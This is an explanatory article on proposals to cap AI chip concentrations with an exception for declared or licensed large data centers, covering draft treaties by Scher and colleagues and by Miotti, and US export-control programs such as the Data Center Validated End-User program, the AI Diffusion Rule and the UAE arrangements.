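# Licensed large data centers as the exception to limits on AI chip concentrations

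## Why a limit on chip concentrations needs an exception for large data centers

Some proposals to slow or halt the development of advanced AI would ban gathering more than a small number of AI chips in one place. They make an exception for large data centers whose operators declare them or obtain a licence, admit inspectors, and accept limits on how the chips are used. No government runs such a regime for AI safety today, but there are draft treaties, American export and reporting rules written for other purposes, and technical work on how an inspector could tell one use of a chip from another.

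The exception is arguably the larger part of a scheme to limit chip concentrations, because a good share of the world's AI computing power is already in data centers that could stay open only under the exception.

### Chips, clusters and units

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialized for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. SIA, the American semiconductor industry's trade association, lists uses from natural language processing to autonomous systems (SIA, 2025). Many accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to render images. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the current era of AI to around 2010 to 2012, when researchers began training models on GPUs.

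Training is computation that changes a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine how it responds. It includes the first long run over a mass of data and the later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that developers call post-training. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests, without changing its parameters. One training run takes far more computation than one answer. But models answer so many requests that Sastry and colleagues judge inference to have already used most of the world's AI computing power in 2024. They cite an older estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90 percent of its workload.

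NVIDIA markets its H100, the field's standard reference chip, for both training and inference. An inspector who counts a site's H100s can therefore learn how much training the site could do, but not whether it does any.

No single chip can train a large model in a useful time, so developers join many into a cluster, in which each chip works on a share of the problem and constantly exchanges results with the others. The links between chips therefore matter almost as much as the chips. The GB200 NVL72, for example, is a server rack (a cabinet of computers) that holds 72 GPUs. NVIDIA says they act like one massive GPU, because each can exchange data with the rest at 1.8 terabytes a second. Links beyond the rack are more than ten times slower. Each GPU has a network card for them rated at 400 gigabits a second, according to the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis. These links use the standard data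 center networks InfiniBand and Ethernet, and are still fast enough to join thousands of GPUs into one cluster.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, explained in its rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a supercomputer typically has thousands of cores working in parallel in one location over a fast network. The agency's definition excludes computers joined across long distances by the internet.

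FLOP, or floating-point operations, are the arithmetic steps in a computation, and their total measures the size of a training run. FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs them. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the H100 at 16-bit precision, meaning on numbers stored in 16 binary digits. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut for skipping zeros, and performance is half as high without it, according to NVIDIA's datasheet (2024). Analysts compare fleets of different chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the lower figure of about 989 trillion FLOP/s.

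US export law has its own unit, total processing performance or TPP. A draft treaty published online with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets out the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS measures trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, without sparsity. The TPP formula includes a factor of 2 because each step counts as two operations. An H100 performs about 495 trillion steps per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or 15,840. At 8 bits it performs twice as many steps per second on numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same. BIS requires anyone applying to export AI chips to add up the TPP of every chip in the application.

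### Why limit chips and not software

A regulator of this kind wants to limit training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* to prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The total computation used in a training run is hard to check from outside. Algorithms, training data and finished models are files, so anyone with a copy can make another without the original going missing.

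Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why chips, as physical objects, are easier to regulate than algorithms. Large-scale AI is detectable because it needs thousands of chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power. An owner or a government can keep someone from using a chip, which is much harder with an algorithm. Chips can be counted and their speeds measured. A handful of companies dominate several key steps in making chips, so a regulator can track new ones from the factory.

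A limit on chips also limits training, because the FLOP in a training run equal the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the fraction of that speed the developer achieves in practice, times the duration. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while 10,000 H100s would take less than two and a half days.

Regulating AI through computing power has weaknesses, which its advocates concede. Computing power is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and some narrow models might be dangerous with very little of it. The bigger problem is that training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year, and they accept that the size of cluster worth monitoring would shrink at the same rate. After three years, a 16-chip limit would fall below a single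 H100. They would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, a step they call controversial and normally a bad idea.

### What a flat ban would close

The best-known draft threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, which Scher and colleagues priced at about $500,000 in 2025. One GB200 NVL72 rack equals about 182 H100s, more than 11 times the threshold, and seven of its 72 GPUs would be enough to exceed the limit. NVIDIA lists the rack at 360,000 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision with sparsity, or 180,000 trillion without, compared with 989 trillion without sparsity for an H100. The rack draws around 120 kilowatts, according to the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood.

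The services that more than a billion people use every week run on much larger fleets of chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and other public evidence, ranked these five data centers as the largest by power in late November 2026. The users' names come from a list Epoch AI published in June.

| Site | Owner | Users | Power for computing (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
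|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

New Carlisle draws more power than Abilene but has less computing capacity, so a threshold in megawatts would sort these sites differently from one in chip capacity. The order also changes quickly. New Carlisle was still first in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on November 6. These figures are all estimates, and Epoch expects its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about 80 percent of the time. Even so, capacity is clearly growing. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity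 at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* now covers 99 sites. In September, when it covered 86, Epoch estimated that those sites held 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. A flat ban at 16 H100-equivalents would shut all of these sites, along with many smaller clusters in universities and ordinary companies.

If the owners split up their fleets to comply, Colossus 2 would become about 92,000 separate installations. Each would need its own premises, because the draft treaty counts chips in the same place as one cluster even if no cable connects them. The owners would lose the efficiency that led them to build large sites, and inspectors would have to visit 92,000 locations instead of one.

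Raising the threshold does not solve the problem either. A limit high enough to let Colossus 2 operate would let its owner train almost any model. At half its rated speed, the whole site could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under 25 minutes, although this would require every chip to work on one run, and Epoch notes that large sites may divide their chips among many users and tasks. No limit on the number of chips can allow serving the public but prevent training a frontier model, because the same chips can do both. A regulator who wants to allow one and prevent the other has to permit large data centers and monitor what their chips are used for.

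Scher and colleagues themselves make a serious case for the flat ban. If the chips survive, a country that decided to break the agreement could start training at once and might finish before anyone could stop it, whereas rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues chose the exception anyway, to keep today's AI in use. They are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would be enough, but this makes the exception depend on inspectors more than its wording suggests.

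### Who holds the chips and who uses them

A rule for large sites has to specify who is responsible for them, and the candidates are often different companies. The chip owner holds title to the accelerators. The data center operator runs the building, including its power, cooling and locks. The cloud provider rents out computing capacity, and a reseller rents some of that capacity and rents it on to others. The customer contracts with the provider or the reseller. The end user may be a firm training a model on capacity it gets through two intermediaries, or a person typing a question into a chatbot.

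Sometimes one company fills most of these roles, as Meta does at Prometheus. At Abilene, Oracle owns the site and OpenAI uses it. Epoch AI lists the user of Helios, a site of the cloud company CoreWeave, as Microsoft, which has cloud customers of its own. Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 that, outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the cloud rental market and most AI developers relied on rented capacity.

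The split between operator and customer matters because the operator can count racks and read the electricity meter without knowing what the chips compute, while the customer knows what it is computing but may never have seen the building.

### Declaration, licensing and public operation

A licensed facility is a site above the threshold that is allowed to operate because it has accepted inspection, monitoring and other conditions. The licensee is the company or public body that holds the permission. The permission can take three quite different forms.

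Under declaration, the operator tells an authority what it has and where, and accepts monitoring, but does not need to wait for approval. The United States briefly required the reporting but not the monitoring. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report the location and total power of any computing cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second (roughly 100,000 H100s) with fast links inside a single data center. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Definitions of a large cluster can differ widely, and Biden's threshold was some 6,000 times higher than one of 16 H100s.

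Licensing reverses the default, so the operator must ask first. The authority may refuse, or it may grant permission with conditions that it can later tighten or withdraw. Proposals to license large-scale use of computing power have circulated since at least 2023. Critics answered that licences would keep out new competitors, centralize power and invite regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies come to steer their regulator. Sastry and colleagues report these objections without settling them. The first objection is especially strong here, because a company that already runs a million-chip site has lawyers and compliance staff to spare and a newcomer does not.

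Under public operation, no private operator could run a cluster above the threshold. A government or an international body would run the large clusters and decide who gets time on them. The United States, Britain and the European Union already fund public computing for AI research, but they don't ban private clusters. Under full public operation, a regulator would no longer have to threaten a powerful licensee. However, the authority would own the machines it is meant to keep in check, so another body would have to inspect it.

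## How treaty proposals write the exception

The most detailed text is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which the United States and China would lead and other states could join. Its rules for data centers fall between declaration and licensing. A government must declare every large site on its territory and admit inspectors, but it needs no permit to keep a site open. Moving the chips or training a medium-sized model on them does require approval.

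These duties fall on governments, so each would need its own laws to bind the companies that own the chips. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 US law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies. They call the draft's numbers best guesses and leave much of the detail to annexes that negotiators would write later.

### Which clusters fall under the rules

The draft applies to any "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. The limits are 15,824 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and 1,280 gigabytes of memory on the accelerators. Two servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit and so are not covered, but three in the same building are. Scher and colleagues also list a pod of 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips and every supercomputer as covered. They include a memory limit to stop developers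 from spreading a training run over many sites that each stay below the capacity limit.

Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the links between their host machines add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they are networked to work on something together. The link limit is a sixteenth of what the network card of a single GPU in a GB200 rack can carry, but it is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so ordinary users should not exceed it by accident. The third test has no minimum speed, so a group that jointly trained a model over slow connections between several cities would also have a covered cluster.

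The proposal by Scher and colleagues covers any large enough set of chips that could be configured to train or run AI, even if its owner uses it to forecast the weather. They didn't draw a sharp line between AI chips and other advanced chips, because they don't think there is one.

Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 chips mainly because a forbidden training run would take a long time on so few. At 8-bit precision and half their rated speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft starts to regulate training, and two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴. At 16-bit precision, reaching the ceiling would take four years. Very few individuals own 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues think the threshold might have to fall to eight, although they expect even 16 to be difficult to enforce.

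### Declaring, counting and moving the chips

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each government would have to find every covered cluster in its jurisdiction, bring it into a declared facility, and send a register to the Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate the agreement. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. Governments would update it at least every 90 days.

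A government would also have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, at home or abroad. The technical body would have to approve the move, and inspectors could watch it. Approval should usually be easy to get, since the draft presumes approval for sales and transfers among member states. But the draft sets no minimum size for a transfer, so unless an annex added one, a single replacement chip would need the same notice as a shipment of thousands. Emergency moves for safety or security could be reported afterwards.

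Broken chips count as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction. Owners may not salvage parts from them without permission, because someone could otherwise repair "scrapped" chips and use them at an unmonitored site.

The declared facilities have to be practical to inspect. Scher and colleagues suggest that an inspection team should be able to reach any of them within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Governments may not spread their chips over more sites than inspectors can monitor or split up a cluster to get below the threshold, and the technical body can order them to consolidate further. Once a site is declared, its government accepts continuous verification of how the chips are used, which may include on-site inspectors.

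Under the draft, governments would also try to keep AI chips in separate buildings from other computers, because mixed sites are harder to check. Scher and colleagues are less sure about this provision, because many sites are mixed today and separating the machines could be more trouble than inspecting them together.

### Who stays and who has to move

Scher and colleagues would let data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents keep operating where they are, under private ownership, if their owners can fit them with the necessary security and monitoring equipment. If a site can't be made secure, its chips would have to go elsewhere.

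Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into a smaller number of shared facilities. The owners would keep their chips and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this "overly onerous", since cloud customers already work this way. They don't specify what would happen to clusters between 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents.

The burden of moving would thus fall on small owners. Sixteen H100s are about as many as a well-funded university lab has, according to the *Summary* of the agreement by MIRI, the institute where Scher and colleagues work. A lab with slightly more than that would have to send its machines away, and perhaps rent space from a company that runs a large data center. Unlike cloud customers, who also work remotely, the lab would not have chosen this arrangement, and it would need an international agency's approval to change providers.

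Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might ease the burden on chip owners by buying their chips outright or by subsidizing electricity for those who move them early. For the United States, they mention the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which lets the government seize private property for public purposes if it pays appropriate compensation. At the 2025 price they use, about $31,000 per H100, the chips in a cluster of 1,000 would cost about $31 million.

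The proposals don't specify whether owners who keep their chips could claim compensation too. For the owner of a very large site, this is the more important question, because the owner would keep the building and the chips but lose the right to train frontier models there.

### What may run in a declared facility

Declared facilities could go on running existing AI models for the public, and could do any computing that has nothing to do with AI. Scher and colleagues give existing versions of ChatGPT as an example of a legitimate service. Training depends on size:

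| Computation in the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance; approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site; approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

The limit on further training exists because between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download some of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from running these models, but they want to prevent large changes to them.

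For a medium-sized run, the developer would have to show the technical body its code and data and estimate the run's total computation. One inspector from each of the two leading powers could then veto the run or demand changes, even if it took place in a third country. The technical body could pause the run later if the model showed worrying abilities.

The exemption for runs below 10²² FLOP makes more sense at a small site than at a large one. Sixteen H100s would take a week to reach that limit. Colossus 2, with every chip working at half its 8-bit speed, would reach it in about seven seconds and could finish thousands of exempt runs in a day. Inspectors monitor all chip use at a declared site, so they would still see this activity, but they would have to decide when many small runs amount to one large one. The draft's definition of a training run helps a little, since it includes large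 searches that train many model variants to find the best settings.

The technical body may also authorize runs above the ceiling for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. A researcher who wanted to train a powerful model to learn how to control it could apply under this provision, but the body's director-general would have to judge the work safe, and either the United States or China could block it.

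All of this depends on the inspectors' methods working. If the technical body decides that it can't verify what a facility's chips are doing, the operator has to switch them off, even if the operator has obeyed every rule.

### Who can change the terms

The United States and China would make the final decisions, as the only initial members of the Executive Council. The council would appoint the director-general, and its consensus would be enough to amend the main text. Other member states could recommend changes, but the council wouldn't have to adopt them.

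The technical body can adjust definitions and thresholds more quickly, subject to a veto by either council member. In urgent cases the director-general can immediately change the size at which a cluster is covered, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The owner of a 12-chip cluster could therefore become subject to the rules overnight. Scher and colleagues want this flexibility because training methods improve unpredictably. But the flexibility would make a declared data center a riskier investment, since its owner couldn't know how long the current terms would last.

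### Why consolidate, and in what order

The case for consolidation is mostly practical. Inspectors need to find chips before they can check them, and today's chips aren't secure enough to be monitored reliably from a distance. Scher and colleagues think gathering the chips is currently the only feasible alternative to destroying them. Citing a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues, they expect that good remote controls would take two to five years to develop, after which consolidation might no longer be necessary.

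Scher and colleagues also have a military reason for consolidating chips in a few large sites. If a country broke the agreement and started to build superintelligence, other countries could more easily watch those sites and disable them if they had to. Declared facilities are therefore potential targets. The draft doesn't require data centers to be far from cities, partly because Scher and colleagues believe the facilities can probably be shut down without much collateral damage. But their appendix on consolidation says some may eventually have to move away from populated areas.

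The same appendix sets a timetable by size, and its deadlines follow closely the time a cluster would need to perform 10²⁴ FLOP:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline to register |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

On the first day, officials would go to the major data centers to stop anyone from smuggling chips out. Monitoring would start with the largest sites, which would cover most of the world's chips early because a small number of facilities hold the great majority of them. Except at the very largest sites, inspectors would arrive at about the time a forbidden run started on the first day could finish.

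This timetable conflicts with the main text of the agreement, which gives governments 120 days to consolidate every covered cluster, including those with 16 to 100 H100-equivalents that the appendix leaves until the second year. The longer deadline is more believable, because Scher and colleagues say that consolidation might require new data center space and that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

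The notes to the main text present staging only as an alternative. For instance, sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents might have 10 days, and those above 10,000 another 30 days. According to the notes, a slower schedule gives states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centers. As a counterpoint, the notes cite the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect.

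Diplomacy would probably come in stages too. Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical path in which the United States and China first track their own chips, then exchange confidential yearly reports that include data center locations and capacities. They would adopt the limits and the exception together only after joint trials of verification. The early steps would be useful even if the later ones failed, since each government would have a list of the other's declared sites.

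### Other ways to write the exception

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP two years earlier, with much looser rules for data centers. Governments would report the amount and location of "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, but the treaty doesn't define "large". They would accept verification at the declared facilities, and would later negotiate a protocol to admit independent evaluators and an international agency to enforce the treaty.

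For models between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, Miotti would require developers and users to show that they follow safeguards, such as security requirements, risk assessments and outside audits. This is close to a licence, but it applies to the company and its model, with no separate permit for the data center where the model runs.

Miotti is far stricter than Scher and colleagues about models above the ceiling. His treaty would ban possessing and using them as well as developing them, and its general obligations do not exempt models that already exist. It would therefore require switching off the 50 to 100 models that Scher and colleagues would leave running. A data center could stay open under either proposal, but it would offer the public much weaker AI under Miotti's.

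Scher and colleagues also describe a licence for individual chips, which they leave out of their own draft. Manufacturers would build locks into all new AI chips, and the chips would work only while several countries kept renewing their approval. If one country left the agreement, the others could disable its new chips by withholding renewal. This arrangement comes closest to a true operating licence, because permission would expire unless the countries renewed it. Chips made before the locks existed would be unaffected.

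| Proposal | Who gives permission | What large facilities may do | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, draft agreement | No operating permit; the technical body approves chip transfers, and US and Chinese inspectors approve medium-sized training | Run existing models, train within the limits, do non-AI computing | Member states, above all the US and China, coordinated by the technical body |
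| Scher and colleagues, chip locks (option only) | Several governments, which renew approval for each chip | As in the draft agreement | As in the draft agreement |
| Miotti | National governments regulate developers and users above 10²¹ FLOP | Train and run models up to 10²⁴ FLOP | Independent evaluators, under a protocol still to be negotiated |

### State power and secret sites

An agreement like this would give governments a great deal of control over computing. Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could misuse parts of it, including the centralization of AI infrastructure and the monitoring of training. They argue that the present course is worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. To limit abuse, they suggest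 shared control between countries, narrowly defined powers and transparency.

The comparison is persuasive only to people who already expect the present course to lead to superintelligence. Anyone else would see the agreement as creating a new danger to prevent one they doubt. The suggested safeguards also do little for data center owners. Only governments can use the draft's dispute procedure, so a company that had to switch off its chips would depend on its own country's courts.

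The other serious objection is that a state could declare most of its chips and hide the rest. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. They think a site with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and one with 10,000 probably would be too, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. According to their timetable, a 1,000-chip site could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. The low ceiling provides some protection, because a run a hundred times larger would take the same site more than three years, giving defectors and spies time to expose it.

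Because declarations alone might not expose a cheating government, Scher and colleagues also rely on sales records, satellite images, electricity use, national intelligence services, and protection and asylum for whistleblowers. A member state could also ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections a year in any one country.

These inspections need the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. Either could also argue for limited physical access to military and intelligence data centers, since the draft allows more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. Each power would then have to rely on its own spies to detect cheating by the other. Scher and colleagues expect this, and their draft has both countries run independent verification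 efforts, but inspectors would still have the least access where a secret project would be most likely.

A country could also stay out altogether. A November 2025 MIRI post discusses the objection that such countries might build superintelligence themselves or weaken the agreement in other ways. To address this, the draft reserves the exception for members. Requests to sell chips to outsiders would normally be refused, though outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member states. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or permanently disable its covered clusters before leaving. This is a strong reason to join for countries that need foreign chips, but a much weaker one for countries that can make their own.

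## What existing export licences ask of data centers

Because other countries need its chips, the United States has already been able to set terms for individual data centers abroad. Its export rules let officials decide which foreign sites may receive advanced chips, who may use them and what the operators must report. The rules exist to keep computing power from China and other rivals, so they don't limit the size of the models an approved company may train. They are still a useful precedent for a safety licence, because officials had to work out what a trustworthy data center should disclose.

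### The Data Center Validated End-User program

A validated end user is a foreign customer that the US government has vetted in advance, so that suppliers can ship controlled goods to it without applying for a licence each time. BIS, the export control agency, had long run a validated end user program for China and India. In 2024 its members included Samsung's and SK hynix's memory-chip plants in China. That October, the BIS rule *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) added a second branch for data centers. Sites could qualify in any country where advanced chips needed a licence, except countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

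Either the operator or its supplier could apply. A committee of officials from several departments, including Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, then reviewed the company's record on export law, its technology plans and its ability to prevent diversion (chips or computing power reaching someone the rules exclude). The committee also considered the host country. The applicant's national government had to assure the United States that it would keep the technology safe and secure, so a well-run data center's application could fail if its government refused.

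| Subject | What the applicant disclosed or promised | What the holder owed after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Types, performance, the address where they would run, and why the site needed them | An inventory every six months, with dates of receipt and who received them |
| Customers | Current and potential customers, unless a law or exceptional circumstances prevented it | A list of current customers every six months, with a description of their use |
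| Use | How much computing power each intended use required | A description every six months of how the site was using its computing power |
| Security | Plans for guarding the building and network, vetting staff, logging activity and handling incidents | Any security conditions in the approval letter |
| Ownership and ties | Owners, subsidiaries, joint ventures, and links to governments, armed forces and blacklisted companies | Prompt notice of any material change |
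| Inspection | Signed consent to on-site reviews by US officials | Access to records on request, including at the site |

Some of these terms would burden a business. Few cloud providers want to give a foreign government the names of prospective customers. Applicants also had to explain how they would keep Chinese equipment out of the data center and Chinese vendors out of its supply chain, which for some operators could mean replacing working hardware.

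BIS approved each site by letter and set conditions to match the risk. The rule's examples include barring anyone who works for a company or country of concern, and refusing to supply such customers with more than a set amount of computing power. The owner could move chips from the approved address only to another of its own approved sites in the same country, and needed separate permission to send them abroad. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts moves similarly.

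BIS could change, suspend or revoke all or part of an authorization. But the program was optional, so a company that BIS turned down faced no new restrictions and could still apply for ordinary licences. If BIS later stopped requiring a licence for a type of chip, the conditions on chips of that type lapsed. A safety regulator couldn't copy either feature, because refusing a safety licence has to mean that the site can't operate, and the conditions would probably need to get stricter as training methods improve.

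It is hard to tell how acceptable operators found the terms. BIS expected the rule to bring in ten applications, but that figure comes from its paperwork estimate, not a count of approvals. The older branch of the program is better evidence that large companies will let in a foreign government's inspectors. Its members also had to agree to on-site reviews, and Samsung and SK hynix did so to get American technology for their Chinese plants. An operator that already has its chips would have less reason to agree.

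### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) counts 18 allies exempt from the restrictions and about 120 countries whose imports were capped.

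The rule also split the data center program in two. A universal validated end user could build in many countries under a single authorization, while a national validated end user needed one for each country. In return, a universal validated end user had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and the 18 allied countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country.

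For example, a company with a million H100-equivalents could have placed 250,000 of them outside the allied group, but at most 70,000 in one country, so it would have needed at least four countries to use the full allowance. These percentages don't limit how much a company builds in total. If it doubled its fleet, it could double its capacity in each country. The limits would keep most of the chips in friendly countries, but they wouldn't prevent a company from building a million-chip cluster in Texas.

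Each recipient could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. An export official can treat that as a small amount because the big cloud companies have far larger fleets, but it is more than 100 times the threshold of 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues propose. Running at half their 8-bit speed, 1,700 H100s would reach the proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week. The allowance also renewed every year, so a buyer could have built up a much larger cluster over several years.

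BIS never enforced the rule. Companies were due to start complying in mid-May 2025, and the baseline security standards for validated end users would have followed in January 2026, according to JD Supra (2025), a site that publishes law firms' articles. Two days before the first deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It was responding to complaints from the technology industry and other countries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

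But the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. BIS formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule also removed the Data Center Validated End-User program and the exemption for small orders, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). No company ever had to meet the 75 and 7 percent limits, so there is no record of how BIS would have checked compliance or responded to violations.

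### Approved companies in the Gulf

While the status of the Diffusion Rule was unresolved, the administration made separate arrangements with individual governments. The United States and the United Arab Emirates signed a framework for cooperation on AI in May 2025. In July 2026, BIS issued *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which keeps the licence requirement for advanced chips but exempts a list of approved recipients.

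Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), a legal summary, says the list includes Emirati government agencies, among them the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations. The list also includes eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. Two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, have approval for only 270 days, until April 6, 2027. After that they must either become "U.S. companies" or apply to BIS to stay on the list.

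BIS decides other companies' applications case by case, considering their ability to comply and their track record. The National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls this process "undefined". The older program, by contrast, listed the plans and records an applicant needed to submit.

The best-documented Gulf condition is investment in American AI infrastructure. The Emirati government reaffirmed a commitment to match its investments with spending on such infrastructure, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026). Licences for Nvidia and the chipmaker Cerebras to supply the UAE and Saudi Arabia reportedly required a dollar of this investment for every dollar spent at home, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

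As part of the arrangement, the Emirati government also promised to prevent diversion and misuse. But BIS justified the UAE's new status partly by the country's military partnership with the United States. That partnership may be a good reason to sell chips, but an inspector can learn very little from it about how a particular data center controls access to them.

### Licences by country and by size

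In early 2026 the Commerce Department considered a worldwide scheme that would have depended on the size of the cluster. Tom's Hardware described three tiers in the draft:

| Planned cluster | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 GPUs | Faster approval |
| Medium-sized | Permission to apply, then a licence; disclosure of business activities and infrastructure use; on-site inspections |
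| 200,000 GB300 GPUs or more, for one organization in one country | Direct negotiation with the US government, security assurances between governments, and investment in American AI infrastructure |

This was closer to the treaty drafts than anything BIS has put into force, since larger clusters would have faced more scrutiny. But the government withdrew its draft within weeks, and a US official told Reuters that it had never got past an early stage. The bottom tier would also have been far too lenient for a safety regulator. A GB300 is faster than an H100, so a cluster of 1,000 GB300s is more than 60 times the size at which the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would begin to apply.

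The November 2026 rule again set licence requirements by country. Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to that group, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. The rule also has a separate licence requirement for data centers that supply more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China and other embargoed countries.

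In the five added countries, recipients headquartered in the United States or with an ultimate parent company there don't need a licence if the transaction is reported. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that whoever exports or transfers the chips must report it to BIS. That supplier knows what it shipped, whereas the validated end-user program required reports from the data center, which also knows what its customers are doing.

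Malaysia seems to be adding its own disclosure duty. Its trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is one outlet's brief report, and much of the duty's effect would depend on how often data centers must report and whether anyone checks the figures.

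The two numbers would be more useful together. A site that imported 100 GB200 racks should need about 12 megawatts to run them at full load, plus power for cooling. If it drew only three megawatts month after month, either the chips would be mostly idle or many would be elsewhere. If it drew 30, it might have undeclared chips. Neither figure would show whether the chips were used for training or inference, but an authority could use them to decide which sites to visit first.

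### Where the parallel with a safety licence breaks down

Export law applies when chips leave the country or change hands abroad. The five largest data centers in Epoch AI's ranking are all in the United States, so none of these schemes would have required them to admit an inspector. A domestic safety licence would have to start with those sites, and its regulator couldn't rely on withholding a shipment because the chips would already be on site.

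The schemes also give the most freedom to the companies that a safety regulator would watch most closely. American companies have their own exemption in the five added countries and eight of the places on the Emirati list. Exempting them makes sense if the danger is that China will get the chips, but if the danger is that somebody will train a superintelligent model, an American company with a million chips is a bigger concern than an unknown reseller with 500.

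BIS says its November rule will make it harder for companies from embargoed countries to train advanced models on American chips. But an American customer could legally do the same training run on the same chips. The agency therefore needs to know who a customer is and who owns it, and can mostly ignore how many FLOP the customer used to train its model.

Another difference is that BIS wants the data centers it approves to buy American chips. It created the validated end-user program partly to make exports quick and reliable, and the Gulf arrangements bring investment into the United States. A safety regulator with similar incentives would be under pressure to approve sites and keep them open.

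The terms have also changed faster than a company can plan and build a large site. The data center program lasted 25 months, and for 18 of them it was tied to a rule that BIS had promised to rescind. Operators might reasonably hesitate to redesign a building around conditions that could disappear after an election.

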